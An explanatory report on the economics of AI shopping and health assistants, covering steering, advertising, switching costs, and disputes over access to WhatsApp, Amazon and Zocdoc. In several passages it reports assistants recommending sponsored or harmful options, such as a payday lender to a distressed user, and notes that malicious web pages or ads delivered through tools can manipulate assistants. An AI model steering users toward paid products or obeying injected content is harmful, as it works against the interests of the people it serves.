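Even an honest assistant can leave some people worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026), a theoretical paper from November, distinguishes two ways of using such an assistant. Under assistance, it shows the shopper the two products that suit them best, and the shopper picks one. Under delegation, it picks one product and the shopper only approves the purchase. In both cases, the assistant knows what the shopper values, and commissions don't affect its ranking.

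A shopper's real benefit from a product is θq − p, where q is the quality, p the price, and θ the amount the shopper would pay for one unit of quality. But people comparing two products give too much weight to whichever of price and quality differs more in percentage terms. If that is the price, they choose as if their benefit were δθq − p, where δ is below 1 and shrinks the weight of quality.

Suppose δ is one half and three washing machines are worth $1,000, $800 and $400 to a shopper. A shop sells the best one for $450 and the worst for $160. Because the shopper gives each machine's value only half weight, the best seems to offer a benefit of $500 − $450 = $50 and the worst $200 − $160 = $40. The shopper buys the best machine and actually gains $1,000 − $450 = $550.

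Now an assistant finds the middle machine elsewhere for $310, and the new competition lowers the price of the best machine to $420. The assistant correctly ranks the best machine first, with a real benefit of $580, and the middle one second, with $490. But to the shopper, the best machine seems to offer a benefit of $80 and the middle one $90. The shopper therefore buys the middle machine and gains $490, which is $60 less than before, even though the best machine was on the list and had become cheaper.

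Delegation avoids this mistake because the assistant would select the best machine. But firms can then charge more for quality, because the assistant gives it full weight. Suppose the three products have qualities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the shop sells the best two, δ is one half, and θ is spread evenly between $0 and $2,000. The paper's formulas give prices of about $65 and $29 without AI. Under delegation they rise to $126 and $52, even though the assistant also offers the third product, at $14. Guo and colleagues show that shoppers as a group are worse off when both of the shop's prices rise in this way.

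Shoppers do better in other cases. If the shop sells the best and worst products, assistance increases shoppers' total benefit wherever the model has a solution, although some individuals still lose. If delegation lowers both of the shop's prices, nobody is worse off. All of these results depend on the assumption about how people compare products, but they show that an audit that checks only whether an assistant's ranking is accurate would miss both the wrong purchase and the higher prices.

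Approval can also become automatic. The Autorité warns that an assistant may reorder the same product without checking the alternatives again. If a commission or the company's ownership influenced the first purchase, that influence carries over to every repeat order. A patient who lets an assistant renew a prescription each month might never see another pharmacy's price.

### When shops and sellers adapt

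Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated one shopping platform and six sellers learning to exploit an AI shopping assistant's biases. A formula replaced the live assistant, with biases set from published tests, including the one by Allouah and colleagues. Over 20,000 rounds of trial and error, the platform learned how to rank and label products, and the sellers learned how much to pay for a high rank and how heavily to rewrite their descriptions.

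Consumers' benefit, measured as quality minus price, fell by 27.0 percent when only the platform learned. It rose by 9.6 percent when only the sellers learned, because the better sellers could afford more promotion. When both learned, it fell by 37.1 percent. Adding the separate effects would give a fall of 17.4 percent, so the combination caused another 19.7 points of harm. The platform sold the top places, where persuasive descriptions worked best, to weaker products. The platform and the sellers did not need to agree to do this, which would make it hard to prosecute as collusion.

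The size of the loss depends on strong assumptions. The top position adds 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price amount to only about 0.15 in total. The shopper also buys something in every round and never leaves the platform, even when its recommendations get worse. With an unbiased shopper, the extra harm shrank from 19.7 points to 0.7. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how the two kinds of steering reinforce each other than of how much real shoppers would lose.

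### The record of search pages and online shops

In the best-known legal case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price comparison service, Google Shopping, in search results. Google displayed that service's results at or near the top of the page, while its ranking algorithms pushed rival comparison sites down. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average, and the first page received about 95 percent of clicks.

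The Commission found that traffic from Google to certain rivals fell suddenly, by 85 percent in the United Kingdom, up to 92 percent in Germany and 80 percent in France. Traffic to Google's own service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom over the period of the conduct. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024, seven years after the fine. Its ruling depended on the circumstances, including rivals' lack of an effective replacement for Google's traffic, and did not hold that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own service.

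The evidence from Amazon is more mixed. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used a browser extension to record what a panel of shoppers saw. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than similar products, with a boost 30 to 60 percent as large as that of sponsored products. In a later experiment, the same researchers hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers, who mostly switched to comparable products. This suggests that shoppers had good alternatives and the brands' presence made only a modest difference to them.

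Lee and Musolff, in *Entry into Two-Sided Markets Shaped by Platform-Guided Search*, studied which offer Amazon features when several sellers stock the same item. Amazon's system favoured its own offers, but shoppers tended to prefer those offers too. Lee and Musolff concluded that this favouring benefited shoppers unless it led Amazon to raise its prices substantially, and they found no evidence of harm from fewer sellers entering. So when a company ranks its own service highly, that does not by itself prove that customers are worse off.

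Amazon's shoppers could also scroll down and compare products, and Google's users could compare results if they went as far as page four. An assistant that proposes one clinic gives the patient no list to compare. Patients may also find it harder to judge a consultation than a pack of batteries, even afterwards.

### Advertising in assistants in 2026

Some companies have begun to sell paid placement in their AI products. Google brought adverts to AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by December. OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026. According to Maier and colleagues, the test reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

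PPC Land reported that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave up its advertising tests in early 2026 because it feared losing users' trust. In February, Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of adverts. In July, the French authority still considered advertising in assistants at an early stage.

Adverts can also reach an assistant through the tools it calls. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies MCP servers that deliver advertising. An assistant without adverts of its own could still receive promotional text from a booking or shopping tool, and the user might see only the resulting recommendation.

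A supplier can pay a commission without buying an advert. Zocdoc charges clinics a fee for each new patient, whether or not the patient sees the word "Sponsored". If every listed clinic pays the same fee, it gives none of them an advantage over the others, but it favours them all over unlisted clinics.

### Whether an assistant can undo steering

An assistant that works for its user could also protect that user from steering by others. It can read past the first page of results, compare several shops and ignore a countdown or a flattering photograph. The models that Allouah and colleagues tested already penalized sponsored products. In Affonso's simulation, replacing the biased shopper with an unbiased one removed nearly all of the extra harm that platforms and sellers caused together.

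Users can sometimes undo an assistant's own steering too. Maier and colleagues tested this with sponsored flights that cost twice as much as the alternatives. They added a short request for a neutral comparison table, which showed the prices side by side, before the recommendation. The share of sponsored flights that the ten open models recommended fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o it fell from 53 percent to zero.

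This remedy works only if the user thinks to ask and the table includes the alternatives. It wouldn't bring back a clinic that the search left out. It also helps less when the right answer is to buy nothing. In another of the experiments, a user in financial distress asked for help, and the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. A table of payday lenders would have shown the cheapest one without suggesting that the user avoid payday loans.

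The protection therefore depends on who pays the assistant's company and what the company owns. An assistant with no stake in the sale can undo much of the steering by shops and search pages. If the company earns a commission or owns one of the clinics, the user needs an outside check, such as putting the same request to a second assistant. Many people already use more than one, and the French test suggests that a second assistant would search different sources. Someone buying a washing machine can easily do this, but a patient with a rash who has just been given a convenient appointment for tomorrow morning has much less reason to ask again.

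## What makes it hard to leave an assistant

A patient who keeps getting poor recommendations can switch to another assistant. If enough people would switch, the company behind an assistant has to treat its users well even if it has few competitors. The economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this idea in *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982).

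### Why a sole seller might behave well

In a perfectly contestable market, any company can enter and leave without losing money. Suppose an assistant costs $10 a month per user to provide, and its only seller charges $25. A newcomer with the same costs could charge $24 and take all the users. Once the first seller cut its price, the newcomer could sell its equipment for what it had paid and leave with a profit. To prevent this, the first seller has to keep its price at $10, so users pay a competitive price even if no competitor enters.

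This works only if the newcomer can recover everything it spends and can win users before the old seller reacts. Suppose it spends $2 million on advertising and on connections to clinics, a sunk cost that it can't get back if it leaves. With 100,000 users at $24, the newcomer would earn $1.4 million a month and recover the money in about six weeks. But a software company can change its price in an hour. A newcomer that expects an immediate cut to $10 won't enter, so the old seller can keep charging $25. The same would be true if the sunk cost were only $20,000.

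ICLE applies the theory to assistants and argues that even unsuccessful entry can discipline the leading companies. The Autorité de la concurrence found that starting an assistant is easier than making it grow. A newcomer can use another company's AI model, but it still has to find users and pay running costs that rise with every request. These costs are higher for assistants that carry out tasks, because they process each request in several stages. New assistants may therefore appear often but put little pressure on the leading companies unless users are willing to switch.

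### How much a provider can charge for staying

Suppose two assistants are equally good, but switching means rebuilding a set-up, which takes time and trouble that a user values at $60. A user who looks 12 months ahead will switch only if it saves more than $60 over those months, so the current provider can charge up to $5 a month more than its rival. If the user looks 24 months ahead, the limit is $2.50 a month.

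The rival could pay the user $60 to switch, but it would have to earn that money back later. Companies that expect to charge existing users more may also compete for new ones with low prices or free use. People choosing their first assistant may then lose little, while those who chose years ago pay the higher prices.

Users who can leave easily partly protect those who can't. Suppose a provider has 100 users, half with a switching cost of $60 and half with one of $12, and earns $4 a month from each before any extra charge. If it charges everyone an extra $5 a month, it keeps only the first half and earns 50 × $9 = $450 a month. If it charges an extra $1, it keeps everyone and earns 100 × $5 = $500, so the smaller charge is more profitable. But if it can tell the two groups apart, it can charge the first an extra $5 and the second an extra $1, and earn $700 a month.

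The provider of a free assistant can collect the extra through commissions or advertising, or by sending users to a clinic that suits the provider better than it suits the users. Users who don't notice the worse service may stay even when it costs them more than $5 a month.

### What a user would have to rebuild

The $60 could consist of the following parts. The amounts are invented, but they show how each service adds to the total.

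| What the user has to rebuild | Cost to the user | Extra monthly charge it allows over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and chat history | $15 | $1.25 |
| Connections to email, calendar and health records | $10 | $0.83 |
| Saved payment details and addresses | $5 | $0.42 |
| Access for family members | $10 | $0.83 |
| Links to clinicians and a pharmacy | $20 | $1.67 |
| Total | $60 | $5.00 |

ChatGPT gained memory in February 2024, Gemini a year later and Claude in September 2025, according to *Portable Memory*, a proposal for a common memory format published by the software company MacPaw. OpenAI explains in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) warn of a "context flywheel", in which the data a platform accumulates about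 its users makes it harder for them to leave if they can't take it with them.

An assistant's connections to other services are harder to copy than its memories. A hospital's access token works for only one app, so the patient has to approve the new assistant separately. Someone who manages a parent's appointments may also need the parent's permission again. Entering a card number takes a minute, but a clinic or pharmacy may have to confirm who the patient is before it lets a new assistant book or order anything.

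Adding services to an assistant can also protect its weaker services from competition. Suppose a rival's booking service is worth $3 a month more to the user, or $36 over a year. That would justify spending $20 to rebuild the links to clinicians. But if the user has to move the whole set-up to get the better booking service, moving costs $60 and the user stays. The user can avoid this by using both assistants, as long as they don't mind passing information between them.

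The total effort of switching can be less than the sum of its separate steps. Once a new assistant can read a patient's email and health records, it can probably work out which doctor and pharmacy the patient uses, which makes the remaining steps easier.

Some users stay with an assistant out of habit, or because it came with their phone or office software. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products grouped around each company's assistant. Many of these products either share data with the assistant or direct users to the company's own services. Colville advocates action against large technology companies, and a long product list doesn't show that people use the assistant. Meta put its assistant in WhatsApp's search bar, where users could not remove it, yet ICLE puts Meta AI's market share below 1 percent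 in January 2026. If that figure measures website traffic, as ICLE's figures for ChatGPT do, it probably misses questions people ask inside WhatsApp.

### What an experiment with search engines found

The best evidence on defaults comes from web search. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues used a browser extension to record the searches of US desktop users recruited in March and April 2024. The final sample had 1,461 people. At the start, 96 percent of participants did most of their searching on Google.

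The researchers randomly assigned Google users to several groups. One group had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it. Another was offered $10 to use Microsoft's Bing for two days, with no later reminder to switch back. A third was offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose a search engine again without payment. A small control group received unrelated instructions.

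| Group of Google users | What happened |
|---|---|
| Had to choose a default | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Offered $10 for two days on Bing | 81% accepted; 46% of those were still using Bing after two months |
| Offered $10 for two weeks on Bing, then asked to choose | 58% switched; 33% of those chose to keep Bing |

Making people choose a search engine had almost no effect because most Google users believed Google was better. Many changed their minds after using Bing for two weeks. Of those who chose to keep it and answered an exit survey, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected. In the two-day group, 38 percent of those who stayed with Bing said they wanted to keep using it, while 42 percent had forgotten to change back or hadn't bothered.

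From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that switching costs were negligible, but that 34 percent of users never paid attention to the choice. In their model, removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent, and Google would still have most users. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly preferred Google would stay on Bing. If browsers started with Bing and asked users to choose later, Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points with almost no loss to users.

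The participants were younger and better educated than the US average, and the experiment didn't cover phones, where switching may be harder. Assistants hold more of a user's set-up than search engines do, so changing assistants probably takes noticeable effort. But many people have already tried more than one assistant, so they are less likely than Google's search users to misjudge a rival they have never used.

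### What the Google search case changed

The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google over its default contracts in October 2020. Google paid browser makers, phone makers and others a share of its advertising revenue to make it their exclusive default search engine. These contracts were worth more than $26 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that the contracts closed a substantial share of the market to rivals, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* (2026).

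Allcott and colleagues quote the ruling on Google's internal experiments, which suggested that making search significantly worse "would not result in a significant loss of revenues". In a contestable market, a company would expect to lose significant revenue if it did that. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's response that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" Google because it gave their users the best experience and would earn the two companies the most advertising revenue. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues partly supports both sides, since most people prefer Google but some would change their minds if they tried Bing.

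Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025 and entered a six-year final judgment on 5 December. Google can't make exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine or its Gemini app, but it may still pay to be the default. The judgment limits default contracts to one year, which gives rivals a regular chance to bid. Google must also share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. Allcott and colleagues estimate that giving Bing Google's data would raise the rate at which users click on a result only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They call this part of their work speculative. A new AI assistant without its own search index might gain more than Bing.

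The judge declined to order a sale of the Chrome browser. He also refused to forbid Google from favouring Gemini within Chrome. ICLE recounts that he thought such a ban would "hobble Google's competitiveness" in a market where its rivals promote their own AI products. So Google can't pay a phone maker to carry only Gemini, but it can promote Gemini to everyone who uses Chrome. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objects that even the limits on AI go too far, because the court did not rule on markets for generative AI.

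Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling. The government wants a ban on payments for default status, and the states argue that without one Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides had asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, but the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, still showed no argument date. The parties are also arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the remedy, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

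### Evidence that people can leave

Market shares have shifted much faster among assistants than among search engines. ICLE reports that ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 86 percent between April 2024 and March 2025 to about 65 percent in January 2026. ICLE sees this as a sign that no company's lead is secure.

However, a falling share doesn't prove that users left. If ChatGPT kept all 86 of its users while the market grew from 100 users to 132, and every newcomer chose a rival, its share would still fall from 86 to 65 percent. The figures show that rivals can attract people, which makes the market harder to monopolise, but the newcomers may have had no set-up to abandon.

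Better evidence comes from early 2026, when some ChatGPT users looked for alternatives after OpenAI accepted a military deal that Anthropic had turned down. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* says Anthropic introduced memory import while users were already looking to switch. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) describes people choosing assistants for their values rather than their performance. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* says there was no significant lock-in, but that it could plausibly develop once companies had to earn more from their services.

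Many people already use several assistants, which makes leaving one even easier because they can compare them without giving any up. But someone who asks both ChatGPT and Gemini about a cough may have connected health records to only one. That person would lose little by no longer asking either assistant for advice, but would lose more by leaving the one that also books doctor's visits.

### What the import tools carry over

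Anthropic and Google both let new users bring memories from another assistant. The user pastes a prepared prompt into the old assistant to get a list of everything it remembers, then pastes that list into the new one. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that covers instructions, personal details, projects, preferences and corrections, as far as possible in the user's own words. Claude then turns the list into separate memory entries that the user can review. The old assistant's provider doesn't have to build anything for this to work, but the new assistant receives only the memories that the old one lists.

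Google launched its tools for switching to Gemini on 26 March 2026. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji, a Gemini product manager, acknowledged that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Gemini can import whole conversations. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* tells users to download their history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it as a ZIP file of up to 5 gigabytes. The process can take up to a day.

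Import tools don't transfer everything. Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini* says the text of chats moves across, but project files and any images or files generated in the old app don't. Work, school and supervised accounts can't use Google's import tool. Google at first excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* has since announced the tool for British users. Anthropic calls its import experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so a patient who moves to Claude would need to check that an allergy has transferred and add it by hand if it hasn't.

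Neither company lists connected accounts, saved payment details, family access or links to clinicians among the things its tool transfers. In the $60 example, a tool that cut the cost of moving memory from $15 to $3 would lower the total to $48 and the possible extra charge from $5 to $4 a month, a reduction of only a fifth. Moving can also reduce privacy, because Google says it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models.

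The remaining parts are technically harder to move. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) explains that chat histories sit in a known place and fit a standard format, while the data that customises an assistant to act for its user is richer and harder to locate. In September 2026, it called progress on portability "inconsistent and very incomplete". Someone who uses an assistant only for questions can probably leave it in an afternoon, but a household that uses one to manage several people's appointments, prescriptions and payments would need much longer.

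### Could a new assistant do the moving?

AI assistants may make it easier to leave almost every other kind of service. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that companies can no longer keep users by making their systems incompatible, because an AI model can translate data between formats and, where a service has no programming interface, operate it through the screen as a person would. The paper cites WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, where the best success rate rose from about 9 percent to 71.6 percent in three years, close to the human score of 78 percent. Rothschild and colleagues expect low switching costs to produce fierce competition between intermediaries such as travel and shopping platforms.

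The argument also applies to assistants themselves, up to a point. The import prompts already use one model to write a user's memories in plain language and another to read them. A new assistant could go further by downloading the old chat history, listing the services the user had connected and opening each login page. Shared protocols such as MCP would help it reconnect to clinics and shops. Moure and colleagues hope MCP could eventually also move memory and conversation history between assistants.

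But the user, and sometimes a relative, would still have to approve access to health records. The old provider may have inferred things about the user that it doesn't show in its list of memories. Giving a new assistant passwords to many accounts is also risky. Marro and Torr warn that malicious web pages can trick assistants into revealing passwords, and that users could become locked into particular systems for running assistants.

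Making it easier to switch assistants also doesn't help people who never think about switching. An assistant could tell a patient that another pharmacy is cheaper and handle the change, but its provider has little reason to let it recommend a better assistant. The patient might then change clinics and pharmacies more often than before but keep the same assistant for years.

A rival could win over such a patient by offering to handle just one errand, such as the next prescription, and taking on more as the patient came to trust it. The patient wouldn't have to move everything at once, and would get the kind of trial that changed people's minds about Bing. This works only if the pharmacy, clinic and shops the patient already uses will deal with the rival's assistant.

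## Which assistants are allowed into the chain

Shops, clinics, messaging services and phone makers can refuse to deal with an outside assistant. Some run their own assistants, and some depend on advertising that an assistant skips. They can also have good reasons, because an assistant working inside a customer's account might expose a password or buy the wrong thing. In 2025 and 2026, companies fought over outside assistants' access to WhatsApp, Amazon's shop and Android phones.

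### Meta and WhatsApp

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has offered its own assistant in the app to European users since March 2025. Rival assistants reached WhatsApp's users through WhatsApp Business, a service businesses use to exchange messages with customers, so users could message them in the same app they used for friends and family.

Meta then changed its terms for business customers. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, was concerned that the new terms kept other AI companies from offering their assistants on WhatsApp and left users with only Meta's. It opened an investigation in December 2025, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommissionen pålægger Meta at åbne for konkurrerende AI-assistenter* (2026).

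Meta offered to readmit its rivals for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continued. Meta had five working days to comply or risk a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue. The Commission had last used such an interim measure in 2019 (The Straits Times, 2026, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*).

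Meta announced an appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach". It objected that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for. Ribera defended the speed of the order, saying "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted" (quoted in The Irish Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*, 2026). The Google Shopping case supports her argument, since the final appeal ended seven years after the fine.

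The Commission later published its full decision, which MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that Meta's fees had restored meaningful access.

Meta's claim that rivals can do without WhatsApp is fairly convincing for ChatGPT, which has a huge audience in its own app and on the web. It is less convincing for a newcomer, because finding users is harder than launching an assistant. The order can last until June 2029 unless the investigation ends sooner. The investigation has no deadline, and the Commission has yet to decide whether Meta broke the law.

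### Amazon and Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The browser runs on the user's computer, but when someone asks the assistant to find an item on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not access its store. Comet did so anyway, and its user-agent string, the short text a browser sends to identify itself, did not show that an AI assistant was active. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the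 string to avoid the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It compared Perplexity's conduct to trespassing with code instead of a lockpick. Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025). It also argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

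On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon during the lawsuit. She relied on Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures, a company that kept triggering messages on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. She saw strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court put the order on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

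On 4 August the appeals court set the injunction aside. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Circuit Judge Smith (2026) explained that the hacking law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer, meaning someone who gains entry to it. The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon's servers directly, so it was the user who entered, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon had argued that Perplexity was responsible for what the assistant did because it acted autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers. The court answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions didn't by themselves amount to entry. It also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

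The ruling is narrow. The court declined to set general rules for AI assistants and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other facts or under other laws. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the ruling concerns assistants that run on the shopper's own machine. An assistant that logs in from its company's servers might get a different result. Smith added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

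Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. On 20 September it began to block Muse, Meta's new personal assistant, with a message that an unauthorised assistant violated conditions its customers had agreed to. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. The next day, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. If the facts do turn out to differ from what Perplexity told the court, the question of who enters Amazon's computers could reopen.

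The dispute is now back in the lower court. Amazon cannot use hacking law against Comet for now, but none of the rulings requires it to let assistants in. It can keep building technical barriers, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that it also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Enforcing its terms against customers would be more awkward, because Amazon would have to punish people who are buying from it.

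### Google, Apple and the phone itself

An assistant built into a phone can open at the press of a button and work inside other apps, which an ordinary app often can't do. On Android phones, Google's Gemini has this advantage. The European Commission has used a procedure under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms, to specify how Google must give other assistants the same level of integration. The procedure also covers sharing Google's search data with companies that offer AI services. In June 2026, the Commission expected to finish within weeks (Crofts, 2026, *Google, Apple need to preserve AI assistant choice, senior EU official says*).

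Google objected that sharing search data would endanger users' privacy. Rita Wezembeek, a director at the Commission, replied that the data would go to reputable search engines, under contracts meant to prevent anyone from reconstructing a person's search history. She called the companies' security warnings a "non-argument", because the law lets them take the steps needed to protect systems and users.

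Her reply shows that the law permits safeguards, but they may not work. An assistant that can read the screen and act in any app could do more damage than one that only answers questions if its maker is careless or someone tricks it with a malicious web page. The rules can also delay products. Apple postponed its new Siri AI service in Europe in June and blamed a lack of guidance from the Commission. Wezembeek said Apple had wanted a "regulatory holiday" that would have shut rival assistants out of the iPhone.

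Unlike in the WhatsApp case, the Commission doesn't have to show that Google broke competition law before setting technical requirements. The procedure also goes further than the US search judgment, which left Google free to favour Gemini in Chrome.

### Why a platform would keep assistants out

*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the largest platforms have little choice but to resist AI assistants. These platforms decide what users see, sell the most prominent positions to advertisers and use the data they collect to sell more. An assistant takes the user straight to the product, so the platform loses advertising and some of its knowledge of what people want. Advertisers may eventually pay the assistant's company instead.

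The paper then considers how a platform could respond. It can build its own assistant, but people also want help with tasks that involve several companies, such as booking a flight, a hotel and a ride from the airport. It can charge for its programming interface, but an assistant that operates the website like a person doesn't need it. Lin and colleagues therefore expect platforms to start disrupting such assistants, but don't endorse it.

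A simple calculation shows when the argument holds. Suppose a shop earns $3 on each order and another $2 from adverts that the shopper sees on the way. If it admits an assistant, it keeps the $3 and loses the $2. If it blocks the assistant, a share *s* of the affected shoppers come to the shop themselves and the rest buy elsewhere. Blocking pays if

*s* × 5 > 3,

so more than 60 percent of them have to come back. The table compares this shop with two other businesses that also earn $5 from each customer who visits in person.

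| Business | Earned on the order | Earned from adverts | Share that must come back for blocking to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking service that charges per patient | $5 | $0 | Blocking never pays |
| Shop that also sells adverts | $3 | $2 | More than 60% |
| Search page that lives on adverts | $0 | $5 | Any share above zero |

These thresholds are lower if a business expects the assistant to charge a fee later. If the fee would be $1 per order, the shop would gain from blocking the assistant once more than 40 percent came back, and even the booking service would gain above 80 percent. A platform might also block a rival to protect its own assistant, which the calculation does not include.

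Amazon fits the prediction well. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*, and many of its customers have accounts, saved cards and a Prime subscription to bring them back. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity, in its appeal, accused Amazon of wanting to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Meta's conduct on WhatsApp probably has more to do with its own assistant, since Meta first excluded rival assistants and only later offered them access for a fee.

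But "compelled" is too strong for platforms in general. Walmart, Target and Etsy helped launch a shared protocol for letting assistants buy from them, and Booking.com and Expedia run apps inside ChatGPT. If one of these companies blocked assistants, they could send customers to its competitors, and fewer people would come back. Lin and colleagues also cite a fall in Google's share of web search to below 90 percent as evidence of the threat. This is weak evidence because a share among search engines wouldn't normally count people who had switched to an assistant.

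### Zocdoc's open door

Like the booking service in the table, Zocdoc charges clinics a fee for each new patient. On 28 October 2026 the company opened its marketplace to outside assistants, which can now search for clinicians and book visits for patients. An assistant must register with Zocdoc and get the patient's consent before it books or cancels an appointment, according to *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026).

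Zocdoc's chief executive, Oliver Kharraz, called this a "contrarian move" because much of the health care industry remained wary of such assistants. Clinics have some reason to be wary, because they can't resell an appointment that an assistant booked by mistake once the hour has passed, the way a shop can resell a washing machine. The consent rule partly addresses this problem.

Assistants were coming to Zocdoc anyway, and their traffic had grown nearly 30-fold since July, although the company gave no starting figure. Registration lets Zocdoc see which assistant made a booking and presumably block any that cause trouble. Zocdoc also risks less by admitting assistants than a single clinic would, because they can't easily replace Zocdoc's connections to practices.

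Zocdoc remains in control even when it opens access on these terms. It can later change the registration conditions, and clinics outside its marketplace gain nothing from the new access.

### Good reasons and pretexts

Security is a serious objection in general, but Amazon's evidence was weak. Amazon cited researchers who had found risks in Comet. Perplexity replied that it had dealt with any such risks and that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Smith accepted that the assistant might create some risk but found the evidence too limited to support an injunction.

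Privacy concerns can be real even when a platform also has a commercial motive. To carry out a task, Comet may send page information and relevant browsing history to Perplexity's servers. In late November 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported a lawsuit over whether Comet's setting for access to that history works. The lawsuit doesn't prove that the setting fails, but it concerns the kind of data a shopper would want to protect. This privacy concern is a stronger reason for a user to avoid an assistant than for a shop to overrule a user who has chosen it.

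A shop has a better reason to object when an assistant uses customers' passwords. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store its customers' login details. Meta says they go into secure storage, where the assistant can use them without seeing them. Hospitals avoid this problem by issuing access tokens. A shop that offered such tokens could fairly refuse assistants that still asked for passwords. The complaint about passwords is less persuasive from a shop that offers no safer alternative.

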